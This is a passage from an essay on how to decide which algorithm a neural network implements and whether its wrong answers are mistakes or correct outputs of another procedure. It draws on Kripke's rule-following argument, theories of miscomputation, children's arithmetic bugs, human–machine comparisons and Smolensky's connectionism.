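| 2(*x* + 1) | two changes: add ½, multiply by 4 | one change: multiply by 4 |
| Memorized answers | change every answer | change every answer |

A network is therefore more likely to be using the first algorithm if it learns 4*x* + 2 faster, and the second if it learns 4*x* + 4 faster.

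Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tested whether 100 small networks that had learned the function 2*x* + 2 computed it as 2*x* + 2 or as 2(*x* + 1). They trained each network further on six pairs of new functions and classified it only if at least five pairs indicated the same algorithm. By this test, 13 networks used 2*x* + 2, 54 used 2(*x* + 1), and 33 remained unclassified. A network's accuracy, on familiar numbers or much larger ones, did not predict its classification. The researchers could read both intermediate values, 2*x* and *x* + 1, perfectly from every layer, so these values did not distinguish the algorithms either.

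If each pair were an independent coin toss, only about 22 networks would have been classified, so the learning speeds are not random. But the six pairs are very similar. A network that finds it easier to learn 4*x* + 4 than 4*x* + 2, for whatever reason, will probably also find it easier to learn 8*x* + 8 than 8*x* + 2. The consistency shows that the networks differ stably in how they learn, but they may still calculate in the same way.

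A test case from Morrison and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They built a tiny network by hand that multiplies by 2 and then adds 2. Under ordinary training, it learned new functions at the speeds expected of a network using 2*x* + 2, but when the training rule also pulled its weights towards each other, the speeds matched those expected of a network using 2(*x* + 1). The starting weights were the same in both cases, so before training the network went through the same steps for any given input. If learning speed defines the algorithm, the network nevertheless implemented a different algorithm under each rule.

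The researchers leave open whether this counts against their method or against the search for matching parts. The training rule matters for predicting how easily more training will correct a failure, but not for predicting the network's next answer, because the current weights determine that answer. On Morrison's account, how quickly extra training corrected BERT's failures on the HANS sentences would be evidence about which algorithm BERT had been using before.

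## Is a wrong answer a mistake in one computation or the right result of another?

When the truncated adder is given 9999999999 + 1, it answers 9999990000. The sum is wrong, but the adder followed its procedure at every step. A schoolbook adder that lost a carry could produce the same digits, and we would call that answer a slip. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know which procedure the device was supposed to follow. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presents an argument that no fact about a person or a machine seems to settle this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that he offered it as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, not simply as his own.

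### Quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's example of someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*, which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should answer 5 to stay consistent with her past use. Kripke calls the suggestion wild, but all her earlier sums fit it, so he asks what fact about her makes it false.

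She could say she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together. But the sceptic can ask the same question about the words in that rule, since she might have used "count" to mean something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

A better candidate is how she is disposed to answer. If we ask her for 68 + 57, she says 125, not 5. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

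People are also disposed to make mistakes. A later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake. Yet we want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. Kripke adds that a disposition determines only what someone will answer, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she should answer.

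One repair is to ask what she would say if she had unlimited time and memory and made no slips. Simon Blackburn compares this to a fragile glass, which would break if struck on Alpha Centauri even though it could never get there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be unchanged there, while a person who could handle the enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that is not evidence about her actual talent for the game.

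The words "no slips" cause a further problem, because an answer is a slip only relative to the function she means, which is what we were trying to find out. Jared Warren tries to avoid this circle by describing normal conditions without mentioning meaning. On his account, she means the function whose values she gives in the overwhelming majority of situations where she is clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted. The encyclopedia entry objects that a clear-headed person could mean quus and keep answering with sums by mistake. To exclude this case, the definition of normal conditions would have to include that she means addition. Warren's proposal deals with occasional slips, but it doesn't help with Smith, who forgets to carry even when she is rested.

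### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke argued in lectures in 1984 that being able to open up a machine does not make it easier to say what the machine is computing. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, much as the states of a program are.

Real machines have limited memory, which matters more for multiplication than for addition. A machine that receives the digits from right to left can add numbers of any length while remembering only one carry, but no machine with a fixed memory can multiply numbers of every length. Real machines also wear out, so any of them will eventually give a wrong answer or none at all. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below some limit and zero for larger ones, where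 the limit exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe. Every multiplying machine that anyone will ever build fits nultiplication as well as multiplication.

A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, but physics can only describe whether it malfunctions considered as an implementation of a particular program. So the natural reply that the machine would give the product if it didn't malfunction already assumes which program it implements. A device that outputs 9999990000 has malfunctioned considered as a schoolbook adder, but is working correctly considered as a truncated adder, which would have malfunctioned if it had output the correct sum. Burgess adds that we also have to say how the machine's states correspond to the program's, which the translation τ specifies in causal abstraction.

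We rarely notice any of this because we usually know what a machine's makers intended. If a machine "fell from the sky", in Kripke's phrase, we would have no such information.

Buechner (2011) argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* that we know a machine has broken down only because we assume it computes the function we take it to compute. Buechner (2018) extends the argument to ordinary computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* and concludes that we may never know exactly what they are.

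Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a minor addition to the standard account of computing a function avoids the circle. For example, one could list physical conditions, such as every gear being intact and the voltage staying within a certain range, and say what the machine would do as long as they held. The list doesn't mention what the machine is for. This seems to answer the problem of wear well, but it helps less with limited capacity. An eight-digit register isn't damaged just because it lacks a ninth digit. Its physical condition doesn't determine whether we should imagine it with more digits and call it an adder, or leave it as it is and call it a device for adding numbers of up to eight digits.

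### Kinds of miscomputation

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says that a computing system *miscomputes* when it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow". He lists five standards we might judge it against. The table applies these standards to a trained network that adds five-digit numbers correctly and fails on eight-digit ones.

| Judged against | Does the eight-digit failure count as an error? |
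|---|---|
| The designers' intentions | yes, if they wanted a general adder |
| The blueprint | no, since the blueprint covers only the layers and units |
| What the engineers actually built | no, since the hardware does every multiplication correctly |
| The program | unclear, since nobody wrote the steps |
| Proper use | only the user's, if the makers offered the network for short sums |

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, separate errors of functioning, in which the system as built fails to work properly, from errors of design. The eight-digit failure is not an error of functioning, and it isn't clearly an error of design either. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, hold that only the designer is responsible for badly written code, but the network's engineers wrote no code for addition. The engineers chose training examples that did not determine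 how the network should handle long sums.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, nothing ever miscomputes. If an AND gate's sensitivity to voltage changes so that it behaves as an OR gate, the gate has malfunctioned as a component. But its physical structure determines which rule it follows, so it now computes OR correctly.

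Dewhurst's view suits a network whose wrong answers come from a stable rule, like those of the truncated adder. It works less well for the slipping adder. If a loose wire makes a device lose a carry whenever the room gets warm, the rule it follows has to include the wire and the temperature. A rule that includes every detail of this kind is no longer an algorithm but a physical description that the device can never violate.

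### What is a trained network supposed to do?

The engineers of a pocket calculator choose its algorithm, so their design shows which internal steps count as correct. People who train a neural network choose a *training objective*, the formula that scores its outputs, but they don't choose its algorithm, so they have no such design to check its internal steps against.

We could still judge the network by its designers' intentions. Turner points out in *Computational Intention* that a mathematical definition becomes a specification only when someone treats it as governing a program. If the designers wanted addition, 9999990000 is wrong whether the network made a mistake in schoolbook addition or correctly carried out truncated addition, so we can't use their intention to determine which happened. Intentions can also vary while the device stays the same. A limited-carry circuit like Intel's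 is faulty as an exact adder but may be a good approximate one. Users of a general-purpose language model have intentions too. Buechner asks which users get to decide what a computer is computing, but doesn't answer the question.

The training objective is more definite, because it is a formula the engineers wrote down. But it scores only the outputs on training examples. If those are sums of up to three digits, the truncated adder and the schoolbook adder both get a perfect score, and the objective sets no standard for ten-digit sums. If the examples are random ten-digit sums, a few have long carries, and the objective counts the truncated adder's answers to those as errors. So it sets a standard for rare inputs only when they are within the training distribution. For a language model trained to predict text, that standard can be wrong, because the objective favours a particular wrong answer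 if people often write it.

A third possible standard comes from the system's own behaviour. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) proposes that what a representation is about depends on the capacities an agent uses to evaluate and reshape its own ways of representing things. Buckner argues that it is hard for theories based on the agent's past evolution or learning to give representations a definite content while still allowing them to be mistaken. Geiger and colleagues apply his idea to networks. If the larger system around a network treats some of the network's outputs as errors and tends to correct them, a simple algorithm might serve as an ideal towards which those corrections pull the network.

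A small adding network with fixed weights has no tendency to correct its errors. A separate program corrected them during training and then stopped. A language model that checks its work is a better candidate. Suppose it adds 1 to 9999999999, answers 9999990000, and then checks by subtracting 1. Correct subtraction gives 9999989999, which doesn't match the original number, so the model has a reason to revise its answer. If it revises to 10000000000, we can call the first answer a mistake by the model's own standard. But if the model also looks only three columns back when it borrows, its subtraction gives 9999999999, and the wrong answer passes the check. Smith has the same problem if she forgets to carry when she checks her sums. Self-correction therefore provides a standard only when the check doesn't have the same fault as the original calculation.

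### The simplest description that fits

We might instead say that a system computes whatever the simplest description of its behaviour specifies, and that any departures from that description are errors. Kripke considered and rejected this for people. Nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and a measure based on human judgement would also need interpreting. Besides, people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest theory of their past answers. This last objection has little force for networks, since nobody needs to explain how a network knows its own algorithm.

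David Lewis defended the related view that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what people find simple. By this standard, "quadding" is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because it means adding in some cases and answering 5 in the rest. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

For devices, we can make simplicity more definite by counting the bits needed to describe the outputs:

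$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the rule} + \text{length of the list of exceptions}$$

On a million random ten-digit sums, the truncated adder gets about 3,150 wrong. If we describe it as a schoolbook adder with errors, we need about 30,000 bits just to mark which sums those are. If we add "looks only three columns back" to the rule, we need a few hundred bits and no list. The slipping adder's errors follow no pattern, so we can't replace its list with a rule. By this measure, the truncated adder's wrong answers are right results of another computation, and the slipping adder's are mistakes. The totals depend on the language we write the rule in, which was Kripke's worry, but a gap this large would remain in most other languages.

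### A circuit with one exception

The count doesn't help when there is a single exception, the case Geiger and colleagues discuss. Suppose a network for the same-relation task is given faces with twenty different expressions, which make 400 ordered pairs, and handles 399 of them correctly. When a smile is followed by a smirk, the units that encode B2, the check on the second pair, take the values they normally have for matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer.

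The natural explanation for the wrong answer, that the network misrepresents the two faces as having the same expression, assumes that the units stand for "these faces match". Strictly speaking, though, the units in the circuit that the network implements stand for "these faces match, or the first is smiling and the second is smirking". A smile and a smirk satisfy that condition, so on this description the units represent the faces correctly.

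Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. If we write every exception into the circuit, no state inside the network can misrepresent anything, and on many accounts no state represents anything either. So to speak of misrepresentation, we have to be willing to prefer a less accurate circuit to a more accurate one.

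Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple circuit may deserve this preference because it is simpler, and because habitually ascribing simple algorithms may lead to better predictions. The circuit itself is simpler, but naming one pair out of 400 takes about nine bits whether we put it in the rule or in a list of errors, so the total description length is about the same.

The suggestion about prediction is more promising. If the network fails because a smile and a smirk produce nearly the same numbers in its first layer, it should also fail on other expressions that look alike, including untested ones. The simple circuit together with this explanation predicts those failures, while a circuit with one exception written into it predicts none of them. The hand-built same-relation network is an example. Its error on 1, 0, 0.001, 0 recurs whenever neither pair matches and one gap is far larger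 than the other, though it could look like an isolated exception. A circuit with that condition written into it would predict every output correctly, but it would no longer separate the comparison of the two pairs from the imprecision that disturbs it.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

We can call an answer wrong without knowing which algorithm produced it, as long as we know which function someone wanted computed. If a device is supposed to add 9999999999 and 1 and returns 9999990000, the answer is wrong whatever algorithm it used. But we can say the device lost a carry only if we know that its algorithm uses carries. The networks that add by rotating angles don't use carries, so their errors must have another explanation.

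Someone who believes that a network uses schoolbook addition can't defend that belief by calling the network's failures malfunctions, since they are malfunctions only if the belief is true. We can avoid this circular reasoning by recording each failure only as an input and an output, and asking how well each hypothesis predicted it. Repeated failures on long-carry sums therefore count against the slipping-adder hypothesis, even though it allows for slips.

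Kripke's sceptic can still propose a rival to whichever hypothesis does best, one that differs from it only on numbers too large for anyone to test. Both hypotheses predict the same failures on every input we could try, so we can't use any out-of-distribution test to choose between them.

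## Would the same failures count against people?

People also make mistakes in long sums, but few of us conclude that they never learned to add. So anyone who takes a network's failures on long inputs as proof that it lacks a general procedure has to explain why similar failures don't prove the same about people. We can call this the *parity argument*.

### Sentences inside sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard reason for being lenient with people in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He distinguished *competence*, what a system knows or can do in principle, from *performance*, what it does under actual limits. English shows the difference because it lets speakers put one clause inside another:

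- The cat ran.
- The cat that the dog bit ran.
- The cat that the dog that the boy fed bit ran.
- The cat that the dog that the boy that the teacher taught fed bit ran.

The same rule produces each sentence from the one before by inserting "that", a new noun and a verb after the last noun. Most readers follow the second sentence easily and lose track by the third or fourth. Linguists still credit these readers with a grammar that allows any number of levels of embedding, and blame the failure on working memory. In the fourth sentence, a listener has to remember four nouns before hearing the first verb.

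A grammar that stopped at two levels would fit people's unaided performance about as well. But it wouldn't explain why a reader with a pencil can work through the fourth sentence, matching nouns to verbs from the middle outwards: the teacher taught, the boy fed, the dog bit, the cat ran.

Some failures do show missing knowledge. For example, someone who speaks only English can't understand Mandarin (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*), and having a pencil wouldn't help.

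### Matching the limits

Firestone, a psychologist, argues that we should compare people and machines only after matching their limits or allowing for them. One of his examples is *adversarial images*, pictures with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. People often can't see the alterations, which some researchers took as evidence that networks process information very differently from us. But a network receives every detail in the image file, while a person's eye blurs much of it. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and then looked for alterations that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the alterations had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

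Firestone's second example instead puts people under the networks' constraints. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people's choices matched the networks' more often than expected by chance.

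Both experiments show that people and networks can give different answers because they take in the image differently or have different answers to choose from, rather than because they recognize objects differently. But neither experiment shows that networks recognize objects as people do, since agreement above chance is a low standard.

In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen made a similar objection to a test of nested sentences. Earlier researchers had found that language models handled such sentences less reliably than people, but they had given only the people instructions and practice. When Lampinen added a short prompt, containing much less than the people's training, large models did better than the people had. They also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on the people. His reanalysis of the earlier data suggested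 that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

The way a tester asks a question can also hide what a model knows. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes a 2024 study by Hu and Frank of fairly small language models. The models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to them, but they did poorly when asked to state a judgement.

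### Faulty procedures and slips

Children's arithmetic has the same problem of interpretation as a network's. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that his answers were random. For 2,975 + 1,828, he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit:

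- 5 and 8 make 13, so he wrote 1.
- 7 and 2 make 9, so he wrote 9.
- 9 and 8 make 17, so he wrote 1.
- 2 and 1 make 3, so he wrote 3.

He did something similar in multiplication, answering 24 for 68 × 46. He multiplied 8 by 6 to get 48 and wrote the 4, then multiplied 6 by 4 to get 24 and wrote the 2. Yet he got 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting on his fingers, so he seems to have had a second method for small sums. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure.

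These researchers call a small, precise error in a procedure a *bug*. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives the example of a pupil who skips over zeros when borrowing. For 305 − 117, the pupil can't take 7 from 5, so she borrows from the 3, leaving 2, but doesn't change the 0 to 9 as she should. She writes 15 − 7 = 8. In the tens column she can't take 1 from 0, so she borrows from the hundreds again and writes 9. This leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds, and her answer is 98 instead of 188. She gets 315 − 117 right, and a test without zeros would never reveal the bug.

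VanLehn separates bugs from slips, such as carelessly writing 7 − 3 = 5. Experts make slips too, so he treats slips as failures of performance, whereas bugs come from mistaken or missing knowledge. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say a pupil has a bug only if the bug reproduces all of the pupil's answers on a test, including the digits of the wrong ones.

We can divide a network's errors in the same way. If it makes only slips, as the slipping adder does, we can still ascribe the same procedure to it. A consistent error like the truncated adder's is a bug, and we should ascribe a faulty procedure instead. But a child who slipped will probably get the same sum right the next time, whereas a network with fixed weights repeats its answer unless something random affects its output. A slip in such a network therefore has to mean an error that follows no pattern across different sums.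 The scattered one-digit errors of the transformers trained on forty-digit numbers may be an example.

Many children don't fit this division neatly. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed. Bugs can also come and go quickly, often without any teaching in between. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989) note in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* that pupils sometimes use one faulty method at the start of a test and another at the end.

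Brown and VanLehn's explanation for bugs, which could also account for this switching, is that a child with an incomplete procedure gets stuck on an unfamiliar problem and improvises a way to continue. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a short guide to the theory, gives an example that closely resembles a failure of length generalization. In two-digit subtraction, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost, so a child may learn "borrow from the leftmost column". With three digits, these are different columns. A child who kept to the leftmost column would answer 166 for 365 − 109, instead of 256. Others might work out the correct rule, or add ten to the ones column without taking anything from the tens.

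If a child switches between such improvisations, the gap in the procedure stays the same. Knowing the gap lets us predict which problems will cause trouble, but not always what the child will answer. Similarly, the one-digit lookahead rule for language models predicts which sums a model must guess on, but not what the model will guess.

### Paper, time and reminders

A system can fail consistently even when its rule is correct. People consistently fail on deeply nested sentences, and we blame limited memory because we have separate evidence for it. Paper or extra time restores their performance, though neither teaches them any grammar. The same limit affects other tasks, such as remembering a telephone number, so psychologists can measure it without using nested sentences.

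Networks have approximate counterparts to these kinds of help.

| Help for a person | Counterpart for a network | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | writing out steps before the answer | the written steps may follow a different algorithm from a direct answer |
| More time | more tokens before the answer | the model may not use them for useful working |
| A reminder | a prompt | the prompt may teach the rule |
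| Lessons | further training | this changes the weights, so it can create an ability that was missing |

The first problem also arises for people. Someone who adds small numbers by counting in her head may switch to columns on paper, so success on paper doesn't show that she was using columns before. For a network, the closest counterpart to paper may be a repair that restores length generalization without changing any learned weights. Lowering the temperature of attention is an example, although it helped only a little.

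Reminders are hard to interpret because a few worked examples can teach a model something it didn't know. Lampinen's short prompt is fairly good evidence that the models could already handle nested sentences, since so little text seems unlikely to teach English grammar. But the prompt may have taught them a pattern specific to the test. McCoy and colleagues taught BERT with 30,000 extra examples, so its success afterwards doesn't show that it had the right rule all along.

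Changing a problem's format can show that a failure came from misreading the problem. Mitchell and her colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and other models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When the grids were images, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but couldn't apply it, for instance because they misjudged the grid's size. They did much better when the grids were text, with a number for each colour. Even then, only about 70 per cent of their correct grids came with the intended rule, compared with about 90 per cent for people. One of o3's rules didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. So when a new format restores performance, it shows that something other than a missing rule had been blocking the answer, but the model may not have found the rule we expected.

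Separating knowledge from limits is also harder in a network than in a person. Training sets both the weights that combine digits and the weights that keep track of them, and these may be the same weights. Suppose someone says that a network knows schoolbook addition but forgets a carry after three columns. If the forgetting affects only addition, calling it a memory limit gives us no predictions beyond those of the truncated adder.

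Some limits have independent support. Engineers know in advance how many layers a network has and how much text it can take in, so they can predict failures on any task that needs more. For other supposed limits, we can look for similar errors in unrelated tasks that make the same demand. But a recurring error isn't enough to establish a limit, because it can also come from a faulty step that two procedures share. That is why the pupil who wrote only the carry made the same mistake in multiplication.

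### Same and different

The parity argument applies only where people fail too. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models analogies between strings of letters, such as "if abc changes to abd, what happens to pqrs?", and then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse.

The best-known case is judging whether two shapes are the same. Firestone considers the gap between people and networks on this task a real difference in capacity, which giving them the same limits doesn't remove. In one study he cites, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on simple visual relations. The networks easily learned to judge whether two objects touched, but stayed at or near chance on same-or-different problems. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the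 best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples.

Human limits can't explain why people did better, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. The task also doesn't seem designed for people in particular, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) argues that these networks solve such tasks by rote memorization.

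Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) reports that Christina Funke and Judy Borowski raised accuracy above 90 per cent in 2020 by using a network with 50 layers instead of six. They had tested it only on shapes like those in training, so Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers trained four convolutional networks and tested them on altered drawings. Thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) reports that Puebla and Bowers' networks tended to be right about shapes that looked like the training examples and wrong about others, such as arrows.

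A thicker outline requires no extra memory or steps, so the kind of limit that excuses people doesn't excuse these networks. A rule for sameness would apply to lines of any thickness. The only remaining difference is that people have seen lines of every thickness, while the networks were trained on a narrow set of drawings. That helps explain why the networks failed to learn the general relation, so it can't be used as evidence that they had learned it.

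Firestone and Puebla went further, telling Nautilus that current convolutional networks lacked a basic ability that more data or cleverer training could not supply. Funke warned against concluding that such networks could never learn the concept, and later work supports her caution. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) claims success for deep networks, and *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) claims it for convolutional networks trained in how to learn new tasks. These claims are evidence against a permanent limit on the architecture, but they don't change what Puebla and Bowers found about their four networks, just as a child who learns to read Mandarin doesn't thereby show that she could read it before.

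## Does a breakdown refute a symbolic description or mark its limits?

Suppose a network's answers match schoolbook addition almost perfectly on short sums and badly on long ones. Some people would conclude that the network never added at all, and others that addition describes it well within a certain range. Smolensky (1988) gave the classic defence of the second view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, arguing that a symbolic rule can describe a network very accurately under good conditions even though nothing in the network applies the rule. He also rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's advice, published the same year, that connectionists settle for a theory of implementation.

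### A network that obeys Ohm's law

Smolensky's example is a network that he and a colleague, Riley, built to answer questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor gets larger. Some of its units represent whether the current, voltages and resistances have each gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the other units, called *knowledge atoms*, stands for one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow.

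Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so if current and resistance both rise, voltage must rise too. Three quantities that can each rise, fall or stay the same make 27 combinations, and 13 of them are consistent with the law. The network encodes the law in the many atoms that stand for allowed combinations, and no single unit represents it.

An active atom pushes the state units towards its own combination, and state units that already match the combination push the atom to become active. Each connection is a soft constraint, which the others can override. *Harmony* measures how well a complete state of the network satisfies all the constraints. The experimenter asks a question by fixing the units that describe what is given. The remaining units then switch on and off hundreds of times, partly at random but with a bias towards higher harmony. A temperature controls how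 random the switching is, and it falls towards zero as the network settles.

In a network of this kind that has settled at temperature *T*, the probability of a state with harmony *H* follows the rule

$$P(\text{state}) \propto e^{H/T}$$

Suppose one state obeys every law and has a harmony of 10, while 100 other states each break a law and have a harmony of 9.

| Temperature | Probability of the lawful state |
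|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 1, but the network must cool slowly or it may get stuck in a worse state. Smolensky says that the network provably reaches the right answer if it has a well-posed problem and unlimited time, so under those conditions its answers always obey Ohm's law.

Under other conditions they may not. With less time, the network is more likely to stop at a wrong answer. If the question gives too little information, several states satisfy the laws, and the network settles on one of them. If the question contradicts itself, no state satisfies all the laws. Smolensky writes of the network that "if it needn't violate the law, it won't", and in this case it tends towards a state that satisfies as many of the laws as it can.

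The laws of circuits therefore describe the network's idealized behaviour, but random switching under many weak preferences produces its answers, both those that obey the laws and those that break them. Viewed coarsely, the process looks like reasoning by rules, because the network settles parts of the solution in nearly the same order as a program that applies the laws one at a time. Smolensky calls the laws a theory of the network's competence and the switching a theory of its performance.

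The example is limited as a guide to trained networks because its designers wrote the allowed combinations into the connections by hand, so we should expect its answers to agree with the laws. If nobody had designed the weights, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the network to behave even roughly like a program of rules. Training on examples that a rule generated makes the agreement less of a coincidence, but mainly for inputs like those examples.

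### What physics adds to the argument

Smolensky compares symbolic rules to Newtonian mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws assume rigid bodies and quantities with definite values, and strictly speaking quantum theory allows neither. Yet physicists still need the laws to explain how everyday objects move. They can derive the laws as an approximation that holds for large masses and low speeds, and the derivation shows where the approximation stops working.

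He generalizes this to the principle that if a lower-level theory implies that some higher-level laws hold approximately in a certain range of circumstances, we may use those laws to explain what happens in that range. He calls this relation *refinement*, to distinguish it from implementation. A computer that implements the programming language Lisp runs every Lisp program exactly as written, whereas Newton's laws hold only approximately in a quantum world.

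Many readers thought no such middle position existed. In their view, if symbols help to explain what a network does, the network implements them, and otherwise we should drop them. One commentator thought Smolensky was abolishing symbols, and another that he was implementing them.

The computer scientist David Touretzky, who read him as an abolitionist, gave the example of a thermostat. Its rule is to turn the heating on when the temperature falls below a set point. But its switch contacts bounce, so the heating flickers on and off for a moment after the temperature crosses that point. We could ignore the flickering, call it a performance error, or add a clause to the rule about how recently the temperature dropped. Or we could give up the rule and write equations for the springs and contacts.

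Smolensky replied that he would write the equations and derive the rule from them as an approximation. The equations should also show how long the flickering hides the rule and when the rule fails altogether, for instance if the temperature changes so fast that the switch never settles. The bracket-counting networks allow a similar derivation, because their step sizes determine how long the count stays accurate enough.

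A network might also follow rules literally when it works in one way but not when it works in another. Smolensky describes a network that can use language and stores a verbal rule as a pattern of activity, retrieves the rule when it applies, and carries it out before retrieving the next. With practice, other connections learn to give the answer directly, before the network has had time to retrieve any rule. Similarly, a language model may apply the carry rule at each step when it writes out a sum column by column, yet it could answer directly by combining an estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Errors in its direct answers would then not be evidence against the claim that it carries when it writes out the steps.

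### Does one wrong sum refute the rule?

In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) argues that addition has no exceptions, so any score below 100 per cent proves that a network has not learned it, even approximately. Wei compares the network with a child who understands addition, who doesn't occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5. On this view, a network that gets 95 per cent of sums right has learned a statistical pattern that correlates with the right answers in the training data.

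Wei also built a network with 99 adjustable weights to show that perfect accuracy is possible. It learned from correct single steps on 16-bit binary numbers. Like the multiplication system that rounds its grid after every step, it applies one learned rule at every position until nothing changes, but it replaces its graded output with the highest-scoring symbol rather than rounding. Wei reports no errors on numbers of up to a million bits. The tests included sums such as 111…1 + 1, in which a carry must cross the whole number, so a truncated adder would have failed them. The million-bit sum of this kind took 1,000,001 steps, while a random sum of the same length took 22.

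Wei's argument is correct about exact implementation, because a single wrong answer rules that out. But a network that gives wrong answers may still have learned part of the rule. Suppose we removed the step that replaces graded outputs with symbols. Wei says a system without some such step accumulates noise over long distances, so the network would presumably start to get long sums wrong, even though its 99 weights were unchanged. If those errors meant it had learned nothing of the rule, we would have to say that the same weights had learned addition when the step was present and had not learned it at all when the step was missing. It is more informative to say that the weights contain the rule for a single column, and that the extra step stops small errors from building up.

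The all-or-nothing view also discards evidence. Wei's principle treats the truncated adder and the slipping adder alike, although the slipping adder follows the right rule and only makes occasional mistakes, as adults do.

### Caloric and planets

An approximate rule can be useful even if the things it mentions don't exist. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's paper, the philosopher Stephen Stich argues by analogy with the history of heat that mental symbols may turn out to be unreal. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier explained heat as an elastic fluid, caloric, that enters bodies as they warm. The theory guided decades of successful research, and Sadi Carnot still relied on it in the 1820s when he formulated an early version of the second law of thermodynamics. Then the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, gave better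 predictions over a wider range. Scientists could find nothing in it to identify with caloric, so they concluded that caloric did not exist.

Stich thinks that if theories about mental symbols are also only roughly right, and theories about networks are more accurate, we should draw the same conclusion about the symbols. He admits that the objects a theory describes sometimes still exist after the theory is replaced. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. Philosophers have no agreed test for whether a replaced theory's objects exist. Stich suggests asking whether anything in the new theory could be the same thing as the object in the old one.

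He doubted that mental symbols would pass. In a symbolic model, someone who stops believing that a hippie touched a debutante adds a "not" to a sentence stored in memory. Retraining a network to change its answer from yes to no changes weights throughout the network, and generally no stable group of units represents the sentence both before and after retraining.

Smolensky answered that heat was a strange example. Scientists abandoned the idea of a heat fluid, but the kinetic theory vindicated and refined the laws of thermodynamics. He also thought it normal for an object that seems solid to become something more abstract once scientists explain it at a lower level. The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton added that a brain could really contain a symbolic system even if the system's specification were an idealization, since people usually do things imperfectly.

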